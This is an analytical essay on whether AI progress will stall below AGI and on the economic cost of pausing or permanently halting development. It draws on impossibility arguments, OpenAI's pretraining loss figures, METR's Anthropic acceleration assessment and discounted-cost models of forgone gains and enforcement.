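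The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. The total prize grows each time someone continues, but whoever stops gets the larger share. On the last turn, the player earns more by stopping. A player who expects this should stop one turn earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every turn back to the first. If both players reason this way, the game ends immediately and they earn very little. In experiments with long versions of the game, most people continue at first and earn much more.

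An AI that nearly always stops on the first turn would therefore earn less than the average person, so it wouldn't be superhuman. If it continues often enough to avoid this, an opponent who has read its code can choose the best moment to stop and earn more than the AI, so it wouldn't be superhuman in that case either.

Ismail explains that the result depends on every one of its assumptions. An opponent who couldn't read the code would have to guess, an irrational one might not use the information, and an AI that could predict its opponent might win. The same reasoning applies to people, since a human expert would also lose to someone who knew the expert's strategy in advance. Ismail makes no claim about whether anyone could build a superhuman AI in practice. The theorem concerns only superhuman systems, so it does not imply that progress must stop before AGI.

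### What the brain shows

People are physical systems and have general intelligence, so the laws of physics permit general intelligence. Chalmers used this to argue that human-level AI is possible. Landgrebe and Smith deny that the brain is a machine of any kind, but Rapaport points out that even the philosopher John Searle, a well-known critic of AI, called our bodies and brains machines.

The human brain doesn't by itself show that a digital computer could do the same things. Someone who accepts that the brain is physical can still agree with Penrose that it does something no ordinary computer can. But there is no accepted evidence that it does, and this would put AGI out of reach only if expert performance depended on it. The argument from the brain also has a small gap because no one person is an expert at everything, but a machine could combine the abilities of many experts.

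It is much less clear how hard AGI would be to build. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that AGI is possible in principle, but quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that so are flying pigs. Evolution took billions of years and an immense number of organisms to produce human intelligence, and we have no instructions for repeating it. The brain's existence therefore doesn't give us a practical method for building AGI, and it is consistent with AGI arriving next year or in a thousand years. But AGI needn't be built the way evolution produced the brain. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said that people can fly although they still don't understand feathers.

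Guerzhoy (2026) applies the argument to claims that AGI is intractable. A physical process on Earth produced organisms with human-level language. If producing them is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. The unlikely event isn't logically absurd, since people could only find themselves on a planet where it had happened. But Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt the standard view that P ≠ NP than to believe in such a coincidence. This reasoning doesn't show that AGI is affordable, because solving a problem that is tractable in the technical sense can still cost more than the world could pay.

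Someone who expects AI to stall permanently below AGI therefore has better grounds in cost than in impossibility.

### Predictions about what machines would never do

An impossibility claim is easier to check when it specifies a task. In the first edition of their book, published in August 2022, Landgrebe and Smith wrote that it was impossible even to begin collecting the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately to any given conversation taken as a whole. OpenAI released ChatGPT three months later. By July 2023, Rapaport thought that ChatGPT arguably gave such responses, though without understanding them. In 2025, GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, and none of this progress had required a revolution in mathematics.

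Taken literally, the claim covers every conversation. No finite test can show that a system would handle them all, and people don't handle them all either. Landgrebe and Smith give examples of machine failures, such as missing a pun or answering an urgent cry for help with a routine question. Rapaport replies that people make both mistakes, and that an AI with these weaknesses might still "rule the world".

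The second edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book still has chapters on why machines will not master language or social interaction. If mastery requires an understanding that no behaviour could demonstrate, this claim puts no limit on what AI can do. They also say that nobody will ever engineer machines with human social and ethical capabilities, which is harder to check because people disagree about what would count as success.

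Van Rooij and colleagues name only broad capacities, such as language, reasoning and perception. They add that anyone who finds an AI very human-like isn't testing it critically enough. A critic who takes that attitude can explain away almost any result.

Sceptics have also been right to doubt some predictions about AGI. The University at Buffalo contrasted the book with Elon Musk's 2020 prediction that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years. AGI did not arrive by that deadline. But the university's announcement said "not by 2025, not ever", and a missed deadline is very weak evidence that AGI will never arrive.

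### Doubts about language models

Some prominent critics of present AI argue that its methods need to change, which is a much narrower claim than that AGI is impossible. Guerzhoy (2026) interprets the computer scientist Yann LeCun as arguing that human-level language requires a world model, an internal representation of how the world works, and that language models lack one. LeCun made the argument in a 2022 paper, *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence*, and the title shows that he was looking for another route. Rapaport cites the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in support of combining machine learning with older symbolic methods, which work with explicit facts and rules.

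A similar distinction applies to the description of language models as "stochastic parrots". Guerzhoy takes it as a comparison with n-gram models, which choose each word based on a fixed number of preceding words and so can't add two numbers of arbitrary length. Even if language models had the same weakness, other programs would not, since ordinary software adds long numbers easily.

Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many sceptical arguments amount to claims about learning. On these arguments, a program with human-level language could exist, and a large enough neural network could represent it, but a language model could not learn it from a feasible amount of data. Even if that is true, another design or another source of data could still succeed.

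If LeCun or Marcus is right, progress should slow as the gains from language models run out, then speed up again when researchers find something better. The slowdown may not be visible if the replacement is ready in time, or if developers add the missing parts to language models and keep the name. A slowdown in language models would therefore support LeCun and Marcus but give little support to Landgrebe and Smith.

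## Has AI progress levelled off, and is a stall in sight?

AI progress has not levelled off, and by several measures it sped up in 2026. It could still slow or stop for years if money, electricity or new ideas run short. Most of the evidence for such obstacles suggests a lull, and very little suggests a permanent stall below AGI.

### Earlier stalls

Both earlier lulls in AI began when funders or customers withdrew. In 1966 ALPAC, a US government committee, concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and American funding for it collapsed. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning review of AI research for Britain's Science Research Council, and the government ended its support for the field at all but a few universities. The second lull began around 1987, when cheaper ordinary computers destroyed the market for the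 specialised machines that ran many expert systems.

The next apparent stall concerned only one stage of training. Developers first pretrain a language model by teaching it to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing and code. They then train it to solve problems and follow instructions, using techniques such as reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. For years the main way to improve AI was to pretrain larger models on more data. In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of this approach had plateaued. Two months later, Caputo (2025) wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that growing evidence suggested pretraining "may be hitting a wall", and that the big companies were turning to models that spend longer reasoning before they answer.

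GPT-4.5, an unusually large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, seemed to confirm this because it disappointed many people. But cost was part of the problem. At the time, spending on reinforcement learning improved models far more than spending the same amount on making them larger, and few data centres had chips that could run very large models cheaply. Companies therefore had good reason to stop enlarging their models even if larger ones would still have been better.

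### OpenAI's loss figures

Until November 2026, outsiders couldn't check whether pretraining had stalled, because companies kept their results secret. That month, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models going back to GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped that developers would use loss as a shared measure when agreeing on limits to development.

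Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads the text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to every possible next token. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came first, p₂ to the second, and so on up to N, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N.

A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of 0. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is easier to picture. A model with a perplexity of 2.7 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

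OpenAI measured all its models on the same data, taken from its own codebase and kept out of their training. The table below gives the losses that Pachocki links to particular abilities.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A 2026 model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |

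Pachocki writes that models with losses below 0.8 also brought transformative cybersecurity abilities, and he expects more such surprises between about 0.70 and 0.68. Nobody could have predicted from the loss alone which abilities would appear at which level.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the loss figures OpenAI published for 13 models, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the earlier rate and less than six months at the later one. However, the later line covers only about nine months of releases, so it is a weak basis for predicting even the following year.

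Loss was almost completely flat for most of the slow period. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, points out that it barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. GPT-4.5 did better because it was larger, but sustained improvement began only with GPT-5.3. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the figures as confirmation that pretraining has not plateaued. That is right for 2026, but someone looking at the data available at the end of 2025 might reasonably have concluded that pretraining would bring no further improvement.

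Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. If so, the flat stretch was partly a period of investment that had not yet produced results.

Toby Ord is concerned that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI made the measurements. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely but possible, since the dataset is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the comparison. In an invented example, a file of code makes 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and 900 under the new one. An old model with a loss of 0.91 per token would have a total loss of 910 on the file. A new model with a total loss of 814 would be about a tenth better, but its loss per token would be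 about 0.904, almost the same as the old model's. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it corrected for the change. An uncorrected change might have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it wouldn't explain why loss fell so quickly two years later.

Microsoft, with OpenAI's permission, also tested its MAI-2 model on the same data with the same tokenizer and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a little evidence that the recent improvement isn't limited to OpenAI, although a flaw in the dataset would affect both companies' results.

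Loss must level off eventually, because no model can predict text perfectly. Programmers make arbitrary choices, such as what to name a variable, that nothing earlier in the file determines. OpenAI doesn't know where the floor is. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.6, but only a quarter if it were 0.3. Pachocki expects the curve to flatten near the floor while each small reduction in loss brings a larger increase in intelligence. Ord's measure of the time between mistakes shows the same effect, which means that a flat loss curve could one day coincide with rapid progress.

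### Rising ability at the same loss

A flat loss curve has already coincided with rapid progress, because loss leaves out everything that developers do to a model after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to OpenAI by publishing the loss curve of Anthropic, the company where he is chief science officer. He also compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports these figures for OpenAI's models:

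| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3, as measured by its lower loss, but scores lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet followed a similar pattern, with nearly the same loss but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

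The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 represents about a year and a half of progress at the pace seen with reasoning models, or nearly four years at the pace of models that don't reason before answering. Epoch AI, the research group that created the original index, found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

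METR's time horizons also show that OpenAI's models kept improving while their loss barely moved. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), GPT-4 could complete programming tasks that take a person about four minutes, while GPT-5.2 could complete ones that take about six hours, a roughly ninetyfold increase. Relying on loss to judge whether AI was stalling would therefore have been badly misleading.

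These measures also have weaknesses. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but the plausible range ran from 5 to 66, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks and there were few left that it could fail. Lee adds that the tasks are self-contained and easy to check, while real work often involves other people, shifting goals and disagreement about the quality of the result. AI could have improved much less at that kind of work. A capability index also has no natural units, so a ten-point gain near the top of the scale may not represent the same improvement as one near the bottom.

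### The pace in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that growth in the best score on its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, roughly when companies began to focus on reasoning and reinforcement learning. Globaia, which charts the index, puts the best score at 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, an average rise of about 14 points a year. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 in November 2025, which suggests a rise of 20 points over the following year. The 20-point figure is approximate because Epoch recalculates the whole index when it adds models and tests, which can shift earlier scores by a few points.

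Progress in mathematics was faster still. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard problems, and the best score on Tier 4, its hardest part, was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. Scores on Tier 4 will now level off whatever happens to AI, because no model can score more than 100%. A plateau in test scores is evidence of a stall only if the test still has room for improvement.

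METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* provides the most detailed evidence on pace. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 key employees. They had access to test scores for unreleased models and to records of Anthropic's computing power and the efficiency of its training methods. By their main calculation, Anthropic's capability index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old rate in one year.

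The unreleased models matter to this result. Mowshowitz accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) that the public models alone could have another explanation, that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise improved at the usual pace. The newer unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend.

METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised METR's staff. They were confident that faster growth in training compute (the amount of calculation used for training) was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's estimate that the use of AI in research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic's pace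 would have risen by about 20% without that use of AI, instead of doubling.

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure for their own work. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since people had answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster to the same degree. The two figures could be compatible, because if AI made slightly more than half of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would take half as long.

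METR's result should be treated with caution. Anthropic could redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much", in a reply quoted by KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR also warns that its index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the acceleration was a recovery. But METR may also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen again very recently.

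Google DeepMind described a steadier pace. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that the company had found no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a constant rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said in an interview published by The News International on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

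The two companies' findings conflict over whether AI is accelerating its own development, but they could both be correct, because the companies use different indices and may differ in how they use AI. Even Google DeepMind's less dramatic finding is that progress has not slowed, whereas a sceptic about AGI would hope to see a slowdown.

### Data, chips and electricity

In November 2026 the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project that convenes an expert panel every five years, gave a much less optimistic assessment of scaling (building AI with ever more compute and data). According to Constantin's summary, *Stanford AI100 report* (2026), the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but thinks that new, high-quality data is running short and that compute for the most advanced models costs too much. It expects further gains to come from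 better algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for longer.

The panel was therefore predicting a change of method. That prediction fits the flat stretch well, since developers were then improving their models mostly by means other than pretraining, but it fits 2026 less well, because pretraining has started to produce large gains again. Data may still become scarce. Reinforcement learning eases the shortage where a computer can check the answers, because developers can then train a model on as many problems as they can generate. It helps much less in fields without such checks, where Ord thinks performance may plateau.

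Compute may not be close to a limit either. IT之家 reports that Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and many with far fewer. The strongest models may be among the exceptions. Even so, useful progress has not always needed the largest possible training run, and a company that can improve a small model can later apply the same methods to a bigger one.

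METR looked for limits on algorithms, data and compute (including compute for experiments) at Anthropic and found no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. No one can tell from a company's internal data whether it will be able to get enough electricity or permission to build in five years' time.

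Electricity and land are perhaps the most visible physical constraints. The Stanford panel warns that data centres are straining supplies of energy and fresh water, and notes a growing backlash against their construction in the United States. Voters there rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. Local opposition could slow construction considerably, but companies can build elsewhere and may overcome power shortages by paying more. These constraints could therefore cause a lull in AI progress or make it more expensive.

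### Money

Investors could stop funding AI before any physical resource runs out. The Stanford panel reports that investment in data centres and chips has surpassed earlier booms, but that AI's economic effect doesn't yet appear in macroeconomic data or companies' returns.

However, the companies that develop the most advanced models are growing very quickly. The Standard's *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion by the end of July 2026, up from about $9 billion seven months earlier, and OpenAI's at more than $40 billion in July. It also reports that both are under growing pressure to generate cash sooner, because interest rates are rising and cheaper models that anyone can download are competing with theirs.

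The sums they have committed are larger still. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, on thezvi, quotes a list of criticisms of Anthropic that includes deals for $500 billion of compute. That is nearly eight years of revenue at July's rate, or about two and a half years at the $190–200 billion that Anthropic projects for 2028. The company can probably meet such commitments if its revenue keeps growing, but would struggle if growth stopped. A fall in confidence could therefore cause the slowdown that investors feared, as it did in earlier AI winters.

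A crash in AI investment would not destroy the chips, the published research or the trained models, so people could resume development once funding recovered. Whether they did would depend on the returns they expected, and a long slump could look like a permanent stall for many years. A crash has clearer precedents than the other obstacles, and it has little to do with whether AGI is possible.

### Harder ideas

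Progress might instead slow because each improvement is harder to find than the last. The writer Ramez Naam made this case against runaway self-improvement in a 2014 essay, *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*. Companies such as Intel already use thousands of engineers and their own latest chips to design better chips, but this has not led to runaway improvement. Naam argues that creating a mind twice as intelligent is probably much more than twice as hard, so a self-improving AI's gains would not keep up with the growing difficulty of the task.

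A simple model shows what this implies. Suppose that reaching intelligence I takes a total of Iᵏ units of work, and that an AI with intelligence I does I units of work per year. A small increase dI then takes kIᵏ⁻¹dI units of work. Dividing by I and adding up the small increases gives the time needed to go from intelligence a to intelligence b:

T = ∫ k Iᵏ⁻² dI, from a to b.

The next table gives the number of years that each doubling takes.

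| Work to reach I | From 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (k = 1) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| I² (k = 2) | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| I³ (k = 3) | 4.5 | 18 | 72 |

If difficulty grows in proportion to intelligence, the AI's intelligence doubles about every eight months indefinitely. If difficulty grows with the square or cube of intelligence, each doubling takes longer than the last and there is no runaway growth, but intelligence still eventually passes every level, including AGI. So Naam's argument, even if it is right, concerns the speed of progress and doesn't imply a ceiling. Progress could still stall in practice if the later doublings took centuries, but to show that they would, one would need to know both k and how far AGI is above the starting point.

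The evidence from Anthropic so far suggests that AI progress is not getting steeply harder, at least over the short term. METR found no strong diminishing returns, which surprised some forecasters. Mowshowitz recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. One year is too short to settle the question, because improvements that only needed someone to try them could run out.

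Today's AI may also lack abilities that more of the same research won't produce. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed experts and reviewed the literature to identify what separates today's language models from systems that could automate most cognitive work. It found eight limitations and described what evidence would indicate progress on each. Tracking these limitations can help detect a stall, because AGI would be held back by the weakest of the abilities it requires, and rapid gains in mathematics and programming are little evidence of progress on those. The limitations may still be overcome, since multi-step reasoning was also an unsolved research problem only a few years ago.

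### The OECD's stall scenario and current forecasts

The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 includes four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, ranging from "progress stalls" to "progress accelerates". In the stall scenario, AI in 2030 is about as capable as it was when the OECD drew up the scenarios. AI has already moved past that level, as the scores in mathematics show. Progress could still stop tomorrow and stay stopped until 2030, but at a higher level than in the OECD's scenario. Each year of continued progress affects the cost of a halt, because people will already have some of the benefits that an earlier halt would have forgone.

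Forecasters disagree mainly about how long AGI will take. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics. This inference depends on other fields following mathematics, where work is unusually easy to check.

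The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait than Patel does. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. That median implies an even chance of full automation by 2040, so Erdil can give at most a 50% chance to a permanent stall short of full automation, and presumably gives much less.

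In 2023 Bengio expected superhuman AI in five to twenty years, or between 2028 and 2043. The safety report he chaired in 2026 was less definite about the pace up to 2030, but the slowdown it describes as plausible would also delay progress rather than cap it permanently.

Landgrebe and Smith forecast a permanent ceiling, but they base the forecast on their argument about modelling the brain, and the trends of 2026 don't support it.

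## What does a halt cost if progress would have stalled anyway?

If AI was going to stall below AGI anyway, a one-year pause would lose at most about one year of benefits from the remaining improvement. A permanent halt would lose those benefits every year, and the total could be very large even if AI would have stalled only a little above its present level. Enforcing the halt would cost extra, and a stall would not limit that expense.

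### The gains a halt gives up

Let G now stand for the extra value AI would produce each year at its stalling point, compared with AI as it is when the halt begins. Suppose this gap would close at a rate k without a halt, so that after t years AI produces an extra G(1 − e^(−kt)) a year, which starts at zero and approaches G.

Economists usually count a benefit for less the longer people have to wait for it. They multiply a benefit t years away by e^(−rt), where r is the discount rate. A permanent halt loses every year's benefit, so its cost is

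C = ∫ G(1 − e^(−kt)) e^(−rt) dt, from 0 to ∞, = G/r − G/(r + k) = Gk/(r(r + k)).

The term G/r is the value of the full improvement if it arrived today and lasted forever. We subtract G/(r + k) because AI would have taken time to deliver that improvement.

If a pause of D years delays later progress by D years and changes nothing else, people get the same benefits D years late. They are then worth e^(−rD)C instead of C, so the pause costs (1 − e^(−rD))C.

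The figures below illustrate the calculation and are not estimates for AI. If k = 20% and r = 3%, the gap to the stalling point halves about every three and a half years. A permanent halt costs 0.2/(0.03 × 0.23), or about 29G, and a one-year pause costs about 3% of that, or 0.86G. Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026) puts US gross domestic product (GDP, the economy's yearly output) at about $32 trillion. If G were 1% of that, the permanent halt would cost about $9.3 trillion and the pause about $275 billion.

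Only about a tenth of the pause's cost falls in the pause year, because AI would have improved little in that time. The rest comes afterwards, while AI remains a year behind where it would have been, so the pause could seem to have cost almost nothing on the day it ended.

On these assumptions, step 4 of the reconstructed argument is right that a stall limits the cost of a halt. But the limit applies to each year's loss, and under a permanent halt those losses continue indefinitely, so the total is limited but not small.

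A pause could delay AI by more or less than its own length. If chips and methods kept improving during the pause, this "overhang" might let developers catch up afterward. If they caught up at once, a one-year pause would cost 0.09G. If the pause instead scared off investors, as wolajacy predicts, and left AI three years behind, it would cost 2.5G.

### Height, speed and the discount rate

The cost is proportional to G, so doubling the value of AI at its stalling point doubles the cost of a halt. Speed matters much less, as the following table shows for a discount rate of 3%.

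| Rate k | Time for the gap to halve | Cost of a permanent halt | Cost of a one-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | 20.8G | 0.62G |
| 20% | 3.5 years | 29.0G | 0.86G |
| 50% | 1.4 years | 31.4G | 0.93G |

If progress is ten times as fast, the cost rises by only half, because most of the loss comes in the many years after AI would have stalled. The discount rate has a bigger effect on a permanent halt, which costs 95G at 1% and 9G at 8%. The lower figure for r may be the right one, because if AI's value grows along with the economy, r should be the discount rate minus the economy's growth rate.

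Nobody knows G to within a factor of ten. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. These forecasts are a rough guide to G because they include gains from existing models, which a halt would keep, and several assume little further improvement in AI.

A stall below AGI would rule out some of the highest forecasts, but not all. One forecast of 18 points assumes that AI automates all work within twenty years. But in a model from Epoch AI, growth reaches 12% a year when AI has automated only 40% of tasks. The model's lead author, Ege Erdil, does not personally expect growth of 30% within ten years, though.

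Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, finds that AI is worth much less if it falls short of AGI. In a scenario where AI never fully replaces human workers or researchers, economic growth averages 2.0% a year from 2025 to 2045, compared with 1.8% without AI, which leaves the economy about 3% larger. In that scenario, a halt could cost at most about 3% of annual output by 2045, and less if existing models would supply part of that gain anyway.

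AI that stalled closer to AGI would be worth more, but perhaps not proportionally more. In Sytsma's model, replacing researchers with AI agents barely raises growth while the agents make up less than a quarter of the research workforce, and the biggest gains come only when they make up more than nine-tenths. If that is right, an AI that still needed people for a large part of research would miss most of the extra growth. The result depends heavily on how fast ideas become harder to find, and Sytsma had to assume that rate for a world full of AI researchers.

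The formula also assumes that AI which has stopped improving adds a fixed amount each year, but such an AI might speed up research in other fields and so raise the economy's growth rate. In a 2023 paper that Cunningham summarises, Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek consider a case in which AI raises productivity by 18% over ten years and also permanently adds one percentage point to growth. If a permanent halt forgoes extra growth of h a year, its cost in years of GDP is h/(r(r − h)), where r is again the discount rate minus ordinary growth. With h = 1% and r = 3%, that is about 17 years of GDP. Once h reaches r, the cost has no limit, even though AI itself has stalled.

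A newer paper by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), gives a reason to doubt this. It assumes that ideas become harder to find as knowledge grows. A lasting 10% increase in research effort then raises the stock of ideas by about 3.4% in the long run, after which growth returns to its old rate. Under this assumption, the cost of a halt does have a limit. The reconstructed argument needs this assumption as well as the assumption that AI stalls.

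### What existing models could still deliver

People could keep using existing models during a halt, and most organisations have only begun to use them. *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that 25% of businesses use AI, according to the US Census Bureau's survey.

Even enthusiastic firms are far from fully adopting AI. In a Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses that had been through its training programme, 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026).

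Korinek and colleagues provide a way to separate the gains from wider use from those that need better models. Their approximation is

productivity gain ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a.

Here 0.6 is the share of national income that goes to labour, m is the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, d is the share of that work that people do with AI, and a is the gain each time they do (as a logarithm, so 0.35 means about 42%). The first and last rows of the next table use the values from the paper's middle scenario. In the second row, the models stay at their mid-2026 level and only their use grows.

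| Case | m | d | a | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.3% |
| 2030, wider use only | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 1.2% |
| 2030, wider use and better models | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 3.2% |

So a halt in mid-2026 would have kept over a third of the gain expected by 2030 and forgone about two percentage points. That may overstate the loss, since people could raise m by finding new tasks for existing models. The effects on GDP are larger because businesses invest more when productivity rises. In the middle scenario, GDP is 8.3% higher by 2030 than it would be without AI. The paper's modest scenario is the closest to a halt, because the gain per task never rises, and in it GDP is 1.6% higher.

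Anthropic made a much higher estimate for frozen models in November 2025. Its researchers had Claude read 100,000 conversations and judge how long each task would have taken without AI. Claude's answers implied time savings of about 80%. The researchers calculated that US labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year if every US business adopted the same models over ten years. They did not count the time people spend checking and correcting the work outside the conversation. Anthropic later roughly halved the estimate to account for the tasks Claude fails (The Decoder, *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*).

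Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from the gain per task. Korinek and colleagues use values of 0.30 to 0.45, which they take from field trials and leading firms, while the figure from Claude's conversations is 1.6. If people used AI for all of the 14% of tasks it already affects, labour productivity would rise by about 4% with a gain of 0.30, and by about 22% with a gain of 1.6. Field trials are the better guide because they measure finished work. But the best models have improved a lot since those trials, so a halt that began now would preserve a larger gain than the lower figure.

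Economists' forecasts give another rough estimate of what a halt would forgo. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to predict US growth if AI progress is slow, moderate or rapid. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, which is close to what the best models do already. The median economist expected growth of about 2% in that scenario, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, and 2.5% across all possibilities.

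The difference is half a percentage point a year. If AI made ten years of such progress and then stalled, G would be about 5% of GDP. With the earlier values of k and r, a permanent halt would cost the United States about $46 trillion, or nearly a year and a half of its output, and a one-year pause about $1.4 trillion. Much of this uncertainty would probably remain even if we knew where progress would stall, because experts in the survey disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how capable AI would become.

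Wider use may itself depend on better models. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) noted that farmers in the Wheat Belt adopted tractors in the 1920s, but that tractors took another two decades to become common in the Corn Belt. According to the research Rinehart cites, this was because early tractors suited only a few jobs, and they spread widely once manufacturers had made them more versatile. If engineers had stopped improving tractors in 1925, Corn Belt farmers might have kept using horses. The slow spread of tractors therefore doesn't show that existing AI has decades of gains ahead of it.

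How far this applies to AI depends on the terms of the halt. If companies could still adapt existing models to particular trades, they could do much of what the tractor makers did. If governments enforced the halt by restricting the supply of chips, running existing models and training robots would become more expensive.

### Enforcement, power and investment

Suppose enforcing a halt costs M a year. A permanent halt then costs M/r to enforce, or about 33M at a discount rate of 3%. With k = 20%, that exceeds the forgone gains whenever M is more than about 0.87G. The closer AI already is to its stalling point, the smaller G is and the more of the total cost comes from enforcement, up to all of it if AI has already reached that point.

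People disagree about the size of M. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments could begin by licensing chip sales and inspecting large data centres, much as they control other dangerous goods. This would cost little compared with the figures above. Enforcement would become harder if better algorithms let people train powerful models on ordinary computers, because inspectors would have to watch far more people. Max Hodak's warning about a surveillance state fits this second situation better than the first.

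An authority able to detect forbidden research anywhere could also use its powers against political opponents. Even a small chance of lasting tyranny could outweigh all the other costs and benefits of a halt, and that risk doesn't depend on how good AI would have become. The risk grows with longer halts and more intrusive inspections, which is a reason to prefer short halts and narrow rules.

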